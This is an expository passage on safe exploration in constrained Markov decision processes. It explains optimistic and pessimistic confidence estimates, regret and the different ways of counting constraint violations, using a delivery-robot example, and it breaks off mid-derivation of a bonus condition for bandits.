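# Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost in safe exploration

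## Learning under a cost limit in an unknown environment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment whose workings it does not know at the start. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, but it can find out what an action brings only by trying it, and some trials do harm. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives two engineering examples: a wireless transmitter has to limit its average radiated power to protect users' health and save battery, and a self-driving car has to limit how often it brakes or accelerates to keep its passengers comfortable. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering the experience needed for learning while keeping such harm under a limit. One family of algorithms does this by planning with deliberately high estimates of both reward and cost.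 The high reward estimates draw the agent towards actions it has not tried, and the high cost estimates hold it back from actions that might break the limit.

### Rewards, costs and the limit

In a Markov decision process, the usual model of step-by-step decisions, an agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state (Belomestny, Gasnikov et al., 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and here those probabilities can also depend on the step. An episode is one run of H steps from the starting state under one policy. The value of a policy π, written R(π), is its expected total reward over an episode.

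A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second quantity. Every action also has a cost, and C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under π. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ,

where τ is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is safe.

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels across a campus. Each trip has two legs, from the depot to a square and from the square to the customer, and on each leg the robot can follow the footpath or cut through a courtyard. The footpath earns a reward of 0.4 per leg. The courtyard is faster and earns 1. The cost is the number of times the robot brakes hard for a pedestrian, which happens with probability 0.1 on a footpath leg and 0.6 on a courtyard leg. The campus allows an average of at most 0.6 hard stops per trip. The robot does not know these rewards and probabilities, but its operator knows from experience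 that taking the footpath on both legs has an expected cost of 0.2. This is a baseline policy, meaning a policy known before learning starts to have an expected cost strictly below the limit.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the robot example |
|---|---|---|
| K | number of episodes | 10,000 trips |
| H | steps per episode | 2 legs |
| S, A | number of states, number of actions | 2 places, 2 routes |
| τ | cost limit | 0.6 |
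| c0 | expected cost of the baseline policy | 0.2 |
| d = τ − c0 | baseline margin, the slack the baseline leaves | 0.4 |
| ρ | Slater margin, the largest slack any policy can achieve | 0.4 |
| δ | failure probability, the small chance the designer accepts that a guarantee fails | 0.05 |

The two margins, ρ and d, are equal here because no policy brakes less than the footpath policy. In general, ρ is at least d, and the agent usually does not know ρ.

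The limit applies to an average, so a robot following a safe policy will still have some trips with one or two hard stops, and these don't breach the limit. The limit also applies to the whole trip, so a high cost on the first leg is acceptable if the cost on the second is low enough. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) contrasts this with limits on each step, where a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another.

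### Why the best safe policy may toss a coin

If the robot may not randomise, its only safe plan is to take the footpath on both legs, which earns a reward of 0.8 at a cost of 0.2 and leaves two thirds of the cost limit unused. Taking the courtyard on one leg raises the reward to 1.4 but the cost to 0.7, which is over the limit of 0.6, and taking it on both legs earns 2.0 at a cost of 1.2. If the robot may randomise, it can take the courtyard on the first leg with probability 0.8 and the footpath otherwise, and always take the footpath on the second. The expected cost is then exactly 0.6 and the expected reward is 1.28, which is 60% more than the robot earns by always taking the footpath.

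The gap also appears with other numbers. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which moving from left to right earns +1 on the main objective and −1 on the constrained one. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, the post's formulas give 0.5 for the best randomised policy and 0.25 for the best safe policy without randomness. The loss from ruling out randomness can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst.

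The same post explains why subtracting a penalty for cost from the reward, which would give an ordinary problem with a single objective, doesn't solve the constrained problem. In the robot's case, the critical penalty is 1.2 per hard stop. Below it, the courtyard is the better route on both legs, and above it, the footpath is. At exactly 1.2, every policy ties, including the unsafe ones, so the penalty alone can never single out the mixture that solves the constrained problem.

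Ordinary planning fails for a related reason. It works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state, but under a shared allowance, the best action at the square depends on how much of the allowance the choice at the depot uses.

Planners therefore change the unknowns. In place of action probabilities they look for an occupancy measure, which *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control* (2021) defines as the expected number of visits to each state-action pair at each step of an episode. Write qₕ(s,a) for the visits to state s with action a at step h. Expected reward and expected cost are both plain weighted sums of these numbers, and Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, state the whole problem as a linear program, the kind of optimisation in which the objective and all constraints are linear. In terms of reward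 it reads:

- maximise Σ qₕ(s,a) · rₕ(s,a), summed over all steps, states and actions;
- keep Σ qₕ(s,a) · cₕ(s,a) ≤ τ;
- for every state and every step after the first, make the visits to the state equal the arrivals from the step before, that is Σₐ qₕ(s,a) = Σ P(s | s′,a′) · qₕ₋₁(s′,a′), where P is the transition probability and the right-hand sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′;
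- make the visits at the first step match the starting distribution, and let no q be negative.

In the policy given by the solution, the probability of action a in state s at step h is qₕ(s,a) divided by the total visits to s at that step. For the robot, one solution has 0.8 visits to "depot, courtyard", 0.2 to "depot, footpath" and 1 to "square, footpath", which gives the policy described above.

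That solution randomises in only one place, which fits a general pattern. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run average rewards, m constraints never require randomising in more than m states. For discounted rewards, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that some optimal policy uses at most m more actions than a non-random one. Allowing randomness also makes the computation easier. The linear program has on the order of SAH variables, and standard solvers handle it efficiently. Without randomness, even checking whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means most computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists.

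### Regret and the √K rate

All of this assumes that the planner knows the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. A learning agent has to estimate them, and in the meantime it runs policies that are worse than the best. Regret adds up the loss:

Reg(K) = Σ [R(π*) − R(πₖ)], summed over episodes k = 1 to K,

where π* is the best safe policy and πₖ the one the agent ran in episode k. A robot that never leaves the footpath loses 1.28 − 0.8 = 0.48 per trip, or 4,800 over 10,000 trips. Its regret grows in proportion to K, the mark of an agent that does not improve.

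Good algorithms achieve regret that grows like √K over K episodes. Suppose the regret is at most 5√K. The total is then at most 50 after 100 episodes, or 0.5 per episode. It is at most 500 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.05 per episode, and at most 5,000 after a million, or 0.005 per episode. The average regret per episode goes to zero even though the bound on the total keeps rising.

Regret does not measure safety, however. A robot that always cuts through the courtyard earns 2.0 per trip, which is 0.72 more than the best policy that respects the limit, so its regret is −0.72 per trip. Yet it brakes twice as often as the limit allows. Efroni and colleagues point out that violations can make regret negative in this way, so a constrained problem needs a separate measure of violations.

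Researchers usually state regret bounds with the symbol Õ, which omits constants and any factors that grow only like powers of a logarithm in S, A, H, K and 1/δ. Two algorithms with the same Õ bound can therefore have quite different guarantees at realistic values of K. For problems without constraints, no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(H³SAK), and many algorithms match this bound up to the factors that Õ omits. In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) wrote out the omitted factor for two well-known methods. It is log K for one and (log K)³ for the other, or about 14 and 2,600 at a million episodes. They also gave the first algorithm whose expected regret matches the lower bound with no logarithmic factor once K is large enough.

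### Confidence intervals and optimism

How does an agent reach the √K rate? It counts. For each state, action and step it records the number of visits N and the average reward and cost it observed, and it puts an interval around each average. The half-width of the interval is the confidence radius. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use

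β = √(Z / max(N, 1)), with Z = log(16S²AHK/δ).

The logarithm contains S, A, H and K because the intervals must hold for all states, actions, steps and episodes at once, with total failure probability at most δ. With the robot's numbers, Z is about 17.8. The radius is 0.42 after 100 visits, 0.21 after 400 and 0.04 after 10,000, so quadrupling the visits halves the radius. Since rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the interval cannot exclude any value until the robot has made at least about 18 visits.

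The classic way to use these intervals is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if the environment were as favourable as the data allow. For rewards, the agent plans with the upper end of each interval. It finds a good policy if the favourable estimate is right, and otherwise loses at most about the width of the interval while gathering data that shrink it. Over n visits to the same action, the radii add up to a multiple of 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n, hence the square root in the regret. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied the idea to many-step planning with an algorithm called UCBVI, which adds a bonus to each estimated value so that, with high probability, the result is never below the true optimum.

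Zamir and colleagues trace the extra logarithmic factors to the bonus and remove them by using smaller bonuses, which let some estimates fall below the true values. This is reasonable for rewards, where an occasional wrong estimate adds only a little regret, but a wrong estimate of cost can put the agent over the limit.

### What happens when the agent is optimistic about cost too

The most direct way to extend optimism to a CMDP is to apply it to both rewards and costs, setting rewards at the upper end of their intervals and costs at the lower end. OptCMDP, one of the algorithms that Efroni and colleagues analysed, works this way. This makes sense because if no cost estimate exceeds the true cost, the best safe policy always looks safe, and the planner never rules it out by mistake.

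Suppose the robot has made 400 trips by the footpath and has never entered the courtyard. The footpath's reward per leg is at most 0.4 + 0.21 = 0.61. There are no data for the courtyard, so its favourable estimates are a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. The planner therefore sends the robot through the courtyard on both legs, at an estimated cost of 0 and a true cost of 1.2. The table shows what happens next, assuming for simplicity that the observed averages equal the true values.

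| Courtyard visits on each leg | Confidence radius | Cost estimate per courtyard leg | Planned cost of the trip | True expected cost of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | covers the whole range | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 197 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

For roughly 200 trips the robot runs at twice the limit, making about 120 more hard stops than the campus allowed. The average of the data is correct throughout, but the subtraction makes the courtyard's cost look low while the robot has seen little of it. After that the planner begins to mix in the footpath, but the true cost stays above the limit and approaches it only as fast as the radius shrinks.

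Bura and colleagues describe the same failure in general terms, noting that a policy can satisfy the limit in the optimistic model and exceed it in the real environment. For OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues proved that the total excess over the limit grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors, so the average excess per episode goes to zero. That may be enough when only the final policy has to be safe, but it does not ensure that every policy the agent runs during training is safe.

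The agent cannot simply restrict itself to safe policies, because which policies are safe depends on the costs and transition probabilities it is trying to learn. A baseline policy gives it one safe place to start, but the robot learns nothing about the courtyard by staying on the footpath. Raising the cost estimates where data are scarce would keep the robot safe, but might also prevent it from ever entering the courtyard. In 2021, Liu and colleagues posed the open question of whether an algorithm can keep regret at the √K rate while holding violations to zero, or at least to a fixed amount, with high probability.

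## What counts as satisfying the constraint

Researchers count violations in different ways, so holding them to zero, or to a fixed amount, can mean several things. Some researchers look only at the final policy. Others add up the excess cost over all training episodes, and they differ on whether a safe episode can offset an unsafe one. An algorithm can meet one of these standards and still break the limit in half of its training episodes.

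### Four standards

Write πₖ for the policy the agent runs in episode k and π̂ for the policy it returns at the end. From weakest to strongest, and each with probability at least 1 − δ, the standards are:

- Final-policy satisfaction: C(π̂) ≤ τ. Only the returned policy has to meet the limit.
- Small net violation: Σ [C(πₖ) − τ], summed over k = 1 to K, grows more slowly than K, typically like √K. Safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones.
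- Small positive violation: Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − τ) grows more slowly than K. An episode under the limit counts as zero.
- Anytime satisfaction: C(πₖ) ≤ τ for every k.

Many papers use "weak" for the net sum and "strong" or "hard" for the positive one.

Anytime satisfaction makes the positive violation zero. A small positive violation implies a small net violation, as Efroni and colleagues note, because replacing negative terms with zeros can only raise a sum. The step from net violation to the returned policy goes through a mixture. Before each episode, the mixture policy draws one of the K training policies at random and follows it to the end. Its expected cost is the average of the training costs, so

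C(mixture) = τ + (net violation) / K.

If the net violation is at most 5√K, the mixture exceeds the limit by at most 0.05 after K = 10,000 episodes. If the net violation is zero or negative, the mixture does not exceed the limit at all. A few learners, each trained for 1,000 episodes with a limit of τ = 10, show that none of these implications holds in reverse.

| Learner | Unsafe episodes | Net violation | Positive violation | Cost of the returned policy |
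|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 15 throughout training, then returns a policy of cost 9 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9 |
| Alternates between costs of 14 and 6, returns the mixture | 500 | 0 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Costs 15 for 20 episodes and 9 afterwards | 20 | −880 | 100 | 9 |
| Costs 9 throughout | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 9 |

The alternating learner goes 4 over the limit in one episode and 4 under in the next. Its net violation is zero and its mixture of policies is feasible, but its positive violation averages 2 per episode, so the total grows in proportion to K, the number of episodes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that such a learner can also have zero regret, because the unsafe policy's extra reward over the best safe policy can exactly offset the cautious policy's shortfall.

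The learner that starts at 15 accumulates a positive violation of 5 × 20 = 100 in its first 20 episodes and none after that. This averages 0.1 per episode after 1,000 episodes and 0.01 after 10,000, so the learner meets every standard except anytime satisfaction. Its net sum returns to zero after 120 episodes, because 100 episodes at one unit under the limit cancel the first 20.

The line between net and positive violation is somewhat arbitrary. If a learner tosses a coin before every episode and runs the policy of cost 14 on heads and the policy of cost 6 on tails, it is running a single randomised policy of cost 10, and its positive violation is zero. A learner that alternates between the two on a fixed schedule produces much the same costs but has a positive violation of 2 per episode. The distinction matters more when the unsafe stretches are long. If a learner spends 500 episodes at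 14 and the next 500 at 6, people exposed only to the first 500 do not benefit from the lower costs later. The coin must also be tossed again before each episode, because an operator who draws one policy from the alternating learner's mixture and keeps it has a one-in-two chance of running the policy of cost 14 permanently.

A bound on positive violation limits how many episodes can be badly unsafe. If the total violation over K episodes is at most 5√K, then at most 5√K/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With ε = 1, that is at most 500 episodes in 10,000 (5%) or 5,000 in a million (0.5%). Müller and colleagues add that the same count covers violations of any size if the agent aims for τ − ε instead of τ, because any episode that exceeds τ is then more than ε above the tightened limit. For an algorithm with a √K bound, ε can shrink like K^(−1/4), so that both the share of unsafe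 episodes and the reward lost to the tightening go to zero as K grows. The bound does not control how the excess is distributed, so a total of 500 could come from 500 episodes that are 1 over the limit or 50 episodes that are 10 over.

### Why linear programs avoid cancelling and multipliers do not

OptCMDP is one of four algorithms that Efroni and colleagues analysed, all of them optimistic about cost as well as reward. OptCMDP and a variant, OptCMDP-bonus, solve a linear program in every episode, and their √K bounds hold for positive violation. To see why, write Ĉₖ(π) for the lowered cost estimate of a policy π in episode k. The linear program only accepts policies with Ĉₖ(πₖ) ≤ τ, so

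C(πₖ) − τ ≤ C(πₖ) − Ĉₖ(πₖ).

As long as the confidence intervals hold, the estimation error on the right-hand side is never negative, so it also bounds each episode's excess, max(0, C(πₖ) − τ). These errors shrink with the confidence radii and add up to order √K, so the total excess is at most of that order, even though safe episodes don't offset unsafe ones.

OptCMDP handles uncertain transitions by searching over all transition probabilities compatible with the data, which requires a linear program with on the order of S²AH variables. OptCMDP-bonus instead plans with the observed transition frequencies and enlarges the bonus to cover their error, so its linear program has about SAH variables. Both algorithms solve a linear program in every episode, which is slow when there are many states.

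The other two algorithms, OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, avoid this by putting a price on cost. They work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − τ),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed price, ordinary backward planning can maximise it. OptDual-CMDP computes the best policy at the current price in each episode. OptPrimalDual-CMDP does less work: it only raises the probabilities of actions that look good at that price. Both then adjust the price by a rule of the form

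λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η (Ĉₖ(πₖ) − τ)),

where η is a step size. The price goes up when the estimated cost is over the limit and down when it is under.

This rule gives a bound on net violation. Each unit of estimated excess adds η to the Lagrange multiplier, and each unit of slack subtracts at most η. If the multiplier starts at zero, the sum of estimated excesses, with slack counted as negative, is therefore at most the multiplier's final value divided by η. With a bounded multiplier and a step size proportional to 1/√K, this sum is at most of order √K. Because slack can cancel excess in the sum, the argument does not bound positive violation.

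Suppose the delivery robot already knows all rewards and costs, so there is no estimation error, and uses OptDual-CMDP's rule to update the Lagrange multiplier with η = 0.1. Taking the courtyard on both legs is 0.6 over the limit and raises the multiplier by 0.06. Taking the footpath on both legs is 0.4 under the limit and lowers the multiplier by 0.04. The robot takes the courtyard while the multiplier is below the critical value of 1.2 and the footpath otherwise. The multiplier starts at zero, so the robot takes the courtyard for 20 trips, until the multiplier reaches 1.2, and then cycles between the two routes.

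| Trip | Price before the trip | Route on both legs | Expected cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.20 | footpath | −0.4 |
| 22 | 1.16 | courtyard | +0.6 |
| 23 | 1.22 | footpath | −0.4 |
| 24 | 1.18 | courtyard | +0.6 |
| 25 | 1.24 | footpath | −0.4 |

Before trip 26 the price is back at 1.20. Over these five trips the excesses cancel exactly, and the average reward is 1.28, the same as for the best safe policy. Net violation therefore stays around 12, the amount from the first 20 trips, and regret stops growing. But positive violation rises by 1.2 every five trips and reaches about 2,400 after 10,000 trips. The best safe policy has to choose at random, but at any price other than 1.2 the planner picks a deterministic policy, so the price keeps crossing 1.2 and the robot keeps switching routes. A smaller step size doesn't stop the switching. With η = 0.01, the robot spends its first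 200 trips in the courtyard and then falls into the same pattern.

Müller and colleagues saw this behaviour in simulations too. They generated a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflict, and ran the Lagrangian algorithms with optimistic exploration. The average errors went to zero, but the individual policies kept breaking the limit throughout the runs. A higher learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller.

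Efroni and colleagues left open whether a multiplier-based algorithm, which takes less computation, can achieve sublinear positive violation. This matters in practice because most modern safe reinforcement learning methods that use neural networks are built on multipliers.

### Getting multipliers to stop oscillating

The earliest positive answer came from Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, uses an augmented Lagrangian, in which the penalty grows with the square of the excess. In each episode it looks for the policy that maximises

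R(π) − (1/2η) · max(0, λ + η (C(π) − τ))²,

with optimistic estimates in place of R and C. The effective price of cost now depends on the cost of the policy under consideration, so a mixture can beat both of the policies it mixes. For the robot with known costs and η = 1, the courtyard wins on the first two trips, and the price rises to 0.6 and then 1.2. From the third trip on, the maximum lies at an expected cost of exactly 0.6. The total positive violation is 1.2, against 2,400 for the plain multiplier.

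For a method that uses optimistic estimates, Müller and colleagues proved √K bounds on positive violation and on the corresponding sum for reward, which counts only episodes that earn less than the best safe policy. They described this as a partial answer to the open question. One reason is that the agent needs a baseline policy and at least a lower bound on its margin d. It first runs the baseline for long enough that the baseline is safe with some slack in every later model, and the length of this phase grows like 1/d² for small d. Computation is also a weakness, because the squared penalty is not a sum over steps and the planner has to approximate the maximum by solving a series of ordinary planning problems. The group presented this as efficient in its 2023 paper but wrote in its 2024 paper that the method lacks the desired efficiency.

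In 2024, Müller and colleagues removed the need for a baseline policy and returned to simple updates. They added two small terms to the Lagrangian, a reward for randomness in the policy and a term in λ² that pulls the multiplier λ towards zero. With these terms, there is only one pair of policy and multiplier at which neither can be improved by changing it alone, and the updates spiral towards that pair instead of circling it. The policies in later episodes therefore approach the best safe policy themselves, a property called last-iterate convergence, so the operator does not need to deploy a mixture of policies.

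The guarantee is weak, however. Both positive violation and the reward loss are of order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. The average violation per episode therefore falls as K^(−1/14), and halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound. The simulations did better than this rate, but only with hand-tuned settings. With the settings from the proof, the benefit took many episodes to appear.

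Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, closed the gap to √K with a different rule for setting the multiplier. Their multiplier is zero if the lowered cost estimate of the current policy is within the limit, and (H + 1)/ρ if it is over. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, it gives a policy no credit for slack.

The high value is large enough that no policy gains by breaking the limit. For the robot it is 3/0.4 = 7.5 per hard stop, so taking the courtyard on both legs scores 2.0 − 7.5 × 0.6 = −2.5, against 1.28 for the best safe policy. In general, no policy can score above the best safe one, apart from estimation error. Each episode's shortfall is therefore at least zero, so shortfalls cannot cancel each other and a small total means they are all small. Because the penalty can jump between its two values from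 one episode to the next, Stradi and colleagues update the policy with a method designed for rewards that change arbitrarily. The algorithm has to know the Slater margin ρ in advance, which is a real restriction. The bound on reward loss grows like 1/ρ, but the bound on violation does not depend on ρ.

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) drops this requirement too, and proves √K bounds on regret and positive violation without assuming that any policy has slack. It also allows rewards and costs to change arbitrarily from episode to episode, and the state space to be very large, provided that rewards, costs and transitions are linear functions of known features. However, it assumes that the agent sees the full reward and cost functions after each episode, instead of only the values along its own path, and that the comparison policy is safe in every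 episode. If the comparison policy only had to be safe on average over the K episodes, no algorithm could keep both regret and violation sublinear.

Multiplier-based algorithms can thus match the √K rate of the linear programs with less computation. Even so, some algorithms published in 2026 bound only net violation, including two that Yu and colleagues use for comparison. Other work aims for violation lower than √K. For example, the algorithm in Zuo, Wang and He's *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps positive violation nearly constant in exchange for a reward loss of order K^(5/6).

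### Guarantees for the returned policy

When only the returned policy matters, researchers usually ask how many episodes the agent needs before that policy is good enough. This number is the sample complexity. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two targets. Both require the returned policy to earn nearly the best safe reward, R(π̂) ≥ R(π*) − ε. They differ in the limit on cost:

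- relaxed feasibility requires C(π̂) ≤ τ + ε;
- strict feasibility requires C(π̂) ≤ τ.

Strict feasibility is thus final-policy satisfaction together with near-optimal reward. Liu, Li and Yang give one algorithm for both targets. It uses raised reward estimates and lowered cost estimates, plans with a multiplier, and returns the mixture of all its training policies. It needs on the order of

SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes for strict feasibility,

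up to constants and logarithmic factors. For the robot with ε = 0.1, the formulas give 3,200 and 80,000. The ratio is H²/ρ², or 25 here, and it grows quickly as the margin shrinks. With ρ = 0.04 it would be 2,500.

The extra factor comes from a safety buffer. Since the algorithm lowers its cost estimates, its policies tend to incur more cost than planned. For strict feasibility, it therefore plans with a limit of τ − Δ. A larger Δ leaves more room for error but can reduce reward. One way to meet the tighter limit is to follow the safest policy, which has slack ρ, with probability Δ/ρ and the best safe policy the rest of the time. The safest policy can earn up to H less, so the buffer reduces reward by up to HΔ/ρ. To keep this loss to at most ε/2, the algorithm sets Δ = ρε/(2H), which is 0.01 for the robot.

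The net violation is then an estimation error of order √(SAH³K) minus KΔ from the buffer. The mixture is safe once KΔ is at least as large as the error, which requires K to be of order SAH³/Δ². Substituting Δ gives the strict bound, up to a constant factor. For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm needs no buffer, and the error only has to fall to order ε per episode.

Neither bound can be improved much. The relaxed one matches the known lower bound for learning without any constraint, so when a small violation is allowed, the constraint adds almost nothing to the data needed. The strict one matches a lower bound by Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, once that bound is converted from their discounted setting to episodes. They proved it for an agent with a generative model, which *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained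 MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) defines as an oracle that returns a random next state for any state and action. The bound also applies to algorithms that learn from episodes, because an agent with a generative model can generate episodes and run any of those algorithms on them. Strict feasibility therefore requires the extra data whichever algorithm is used.

However, Liu, Li and Yang's strict guarantee covers only the mixture. Early in training, the confidence radii are far larger than the buffer, so the agent can run policies that go well over the cost limit. Each of those policies stays in the mixture with weight 1/K, and cautious later policies offset them. The algorithm also needs ρ as an input to set the buffer.

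### Which standard suits which task

Final-policy satisfaction is enough when the agent trains in a simulator. A simulated car that leaves the road harms nobody, and reckless exploration may be the fastest way to collect data. The guarantee applies only to the simulated environment, so how well it carries over to the real one depends on how accurate the simulator's costs and transitions are. A designer who knows they are slightly wrong gains little from requiring strict feasibility, and could use the relaxed version with a lower limit.

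Net violation suits costs that add up and cancel. If a company gives an advertising system a fixed monthly budget, the system can make up for overspending on Monday by underspending on Tuesday. The same holds for a battery-powered device with a limit on average energy use, as long as the battery can last through periods of high use. In such cases, a bound on positive violation would forbid useful flexibility.

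On a physical system, a good episode often cannot undo a bad one. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that hits a wall. Driving with extra care in the next episode does not repair the vehicle. Zuo and colleagues mention power grids, where repeated violations cause mechanical and thermal stress. Positive violation is a natural measure for this kind of wear, since each excess adds to the damage and a small one does little harm.

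Zuo and colleagues also cite automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can cause irreversible harm. This example supports a stricter standard than the one they use it to justify. A nearly constant positive violation still allows a few severe breaches, most likely in early episodes, when the agent has the least data. Protecting patients in those episodes requires anytime satisfaction. If even one unlucky run over the limit is unacceptable, the task requires limits on single steps or on realised cost.

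Anytime satisfaction also requires more prior knowledge than the other standards. As Müller and colleagues point out, an agent that has no information about costs and transitions cannot identify an unsafe action before trying it at least once, so it cannot rule out a violation in its first episode. It can guarantee at best a small positive violation. Algorithms that satisfy the limit from the first episode, such as OptPess-LP and DOPE, rely on a baseline policy.

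## Combining a high reward estimate with a high cost estimate in one-step choices

An agent can explore safely by following a baseline policy most of the time and mixing in a new action with a small probability. If that probability is small enough, the agent's expected cost stays within the limit even if the new action has the highest possible cost. This is easiest to see in a bandit problem, where each episode is a single choice (H = 1) from a single state (S = 1). In each of K rounds, the agent picks one of A actions and observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost, whose averages lie between 0 and 1.

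Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, built an algorithm on this idea, which Liu and colleagues later carried over to CMDPs. A policy in this bandit problem assigns a probability to each action, and the policy's expected cost must be at most τ in every round. Any unused part of τ does not carry over to the next round, unlike in "bandits with knapsacks", where all rounds draw on one budget.

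### The optimistic-pessimistic rule

The algorithm for separate actions is called OPB, for optimistic-pessimistic bandit. In each round it takes four steps:

1. For every action, compute the average observed reward, the average observed cost and the confidence radius β.
2. Raise the cost estimate by β and the reward estimate by αβ, where α is a fixed number greater than 1. For the baseline action, use the known cost c0.
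3. Among all mixtures of actions whose raised expected cost is at most τ, find the one with the highest raised expected reward.
4. Draw an action from this mixture and record its reward and cost.

The third step always has a solution, because the baseline alone meets the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, no raised cost estimate is ever below the true cost. The true expected cost of the chosen mixture is then at most its raised expected cost, which is at most τ, so OPB achieves anytime satisfaction. This argument does not use the reward estimates, so the guarantee holds however inaccurate they are.

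The third step is a small linear program. Because it has only one constraint, the best mixture needs at most two actions. The agent can find that mixture by checking each action alone and each pair of actions, which is 55 cases for ten actions.

### How the agent moves from the baseline to a new action

Suppose the delivery robot makes one choice per trip, between its usual footpath and a new route. The cost is the probability of a hard stop, the limit is τ = 0.5 and the footpath has cost c0 = 0.2, so the baseline margin is d = 0.3. Let u be the raised cost estimate of the new route. If the robot takes the new route with probability w and the footpath otherwise, the raised expected cost is wu + (1 − w)c0. Setting this equal to τ gives the largest probability allowed,

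w = (τ − c0) / (u − c0),

or 1 if u is at most τ. Suppose the robot estimates the cost of the new route at 0.6 ± 0.2. Then u = 0.8 and w = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Once the estimate is 0.45 ± 0.05, u is 0.5 and the robot can take the new route on every trip.

The table shows the robot's trips, starting with the first. We assume that the new route has a true cost of 0.45 and a true reward of 0.9, and that the footpath has a true reward of 0.3.

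| Cost estimate of the new route | Raised estimate u | Probability of the new route | True expected cost | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no data | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Pessimism about cost therefore doesn't keep the robot away from the new route. Even with no data, it can take the route on three trips in eight, because a cost of 1 on those trips and 0.2 on the rest averages 0.5. Trips on the new route shrink the confidence radius, which raises the probability of taking it again. The drawback is the unused slack in the fourth column. Until the last row, the robot could have taken the new route more often without breaking the limit, but it didn't have enough data to establish this.

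The same rule works if the new route's true cost is over the limit. If that cost is 0.6, the probability of choosing the new route rises towards 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 as the radius shrinks, and the expected cost approaches 0.5. If the true cost is 0.5, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it while any uncertainty is left.

### Why the reward bonus must be larger than usual

A bonus of one confidence radius is enough in an ordinary bandit but not under a cost limit, because the agent may not be allowed to choose the best action. In the second row of the table, the robot can take the new route on only half of its trips, so only half of that route's high reward counts.

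A third route has a reward of 0.75 and a cost of exactly 0.5, and the robot knows both almost perfectly. If the robot estimates the new route's reward at 0.9 ± 0.2 and adds one radius, it plans with 1.1. Mixing the new route equally with the footpath then seems to be worth 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.70, which is less than 0.75. The robot therefore takes the third route, gathers no more data on the new one and faces the same comparison on the next trip. It loses 0.15 on every trip, so its regret grows in proportion to K.

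To prevent this, the mixture has to look at least as good as the best safe policy. Let r be the true reward of the best action, r0 the reward of the baseline, and b the amount by which the raised reward estimate exceeds r. The condition is

w(r + b) + (1 − w)r0 ≥ r.

Solving for b and substituting the formula for w gives

b ≥ (r − r0)(1 − w)/w = (r − r0)(u − τ)/(τ − c0).

For the robot with u = 0.8, b must be at least 0.6 × 0.3/0.3 = 0.6. The new route then has an estimated reward of 1.5 and the mixture has an estimated value of 0.90, so the robot prefers the mixture to the third route. Rewards are at most 1, but capping the estimate there would reduce the mixture's estimated value to 0.65 and keep the robot on the third route. The enlarged bonus goes beyond a plausible guess about the reward because it also makes up for the small probability with which the agent may try the action.

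The agent can't compute this bound on b directly, because it doesn't know r. But both sides shrink with the confidence radius, so one multiplier α works in every round:

- The average observed reward can be at most β below r. After the agent adds αβ, the estimate exceeds r by at least (α − 1)β.
- The true cost of the best action is at most τ, so its average observed cost is at most τ + β and its raised estimate u is at most τ + 2β.

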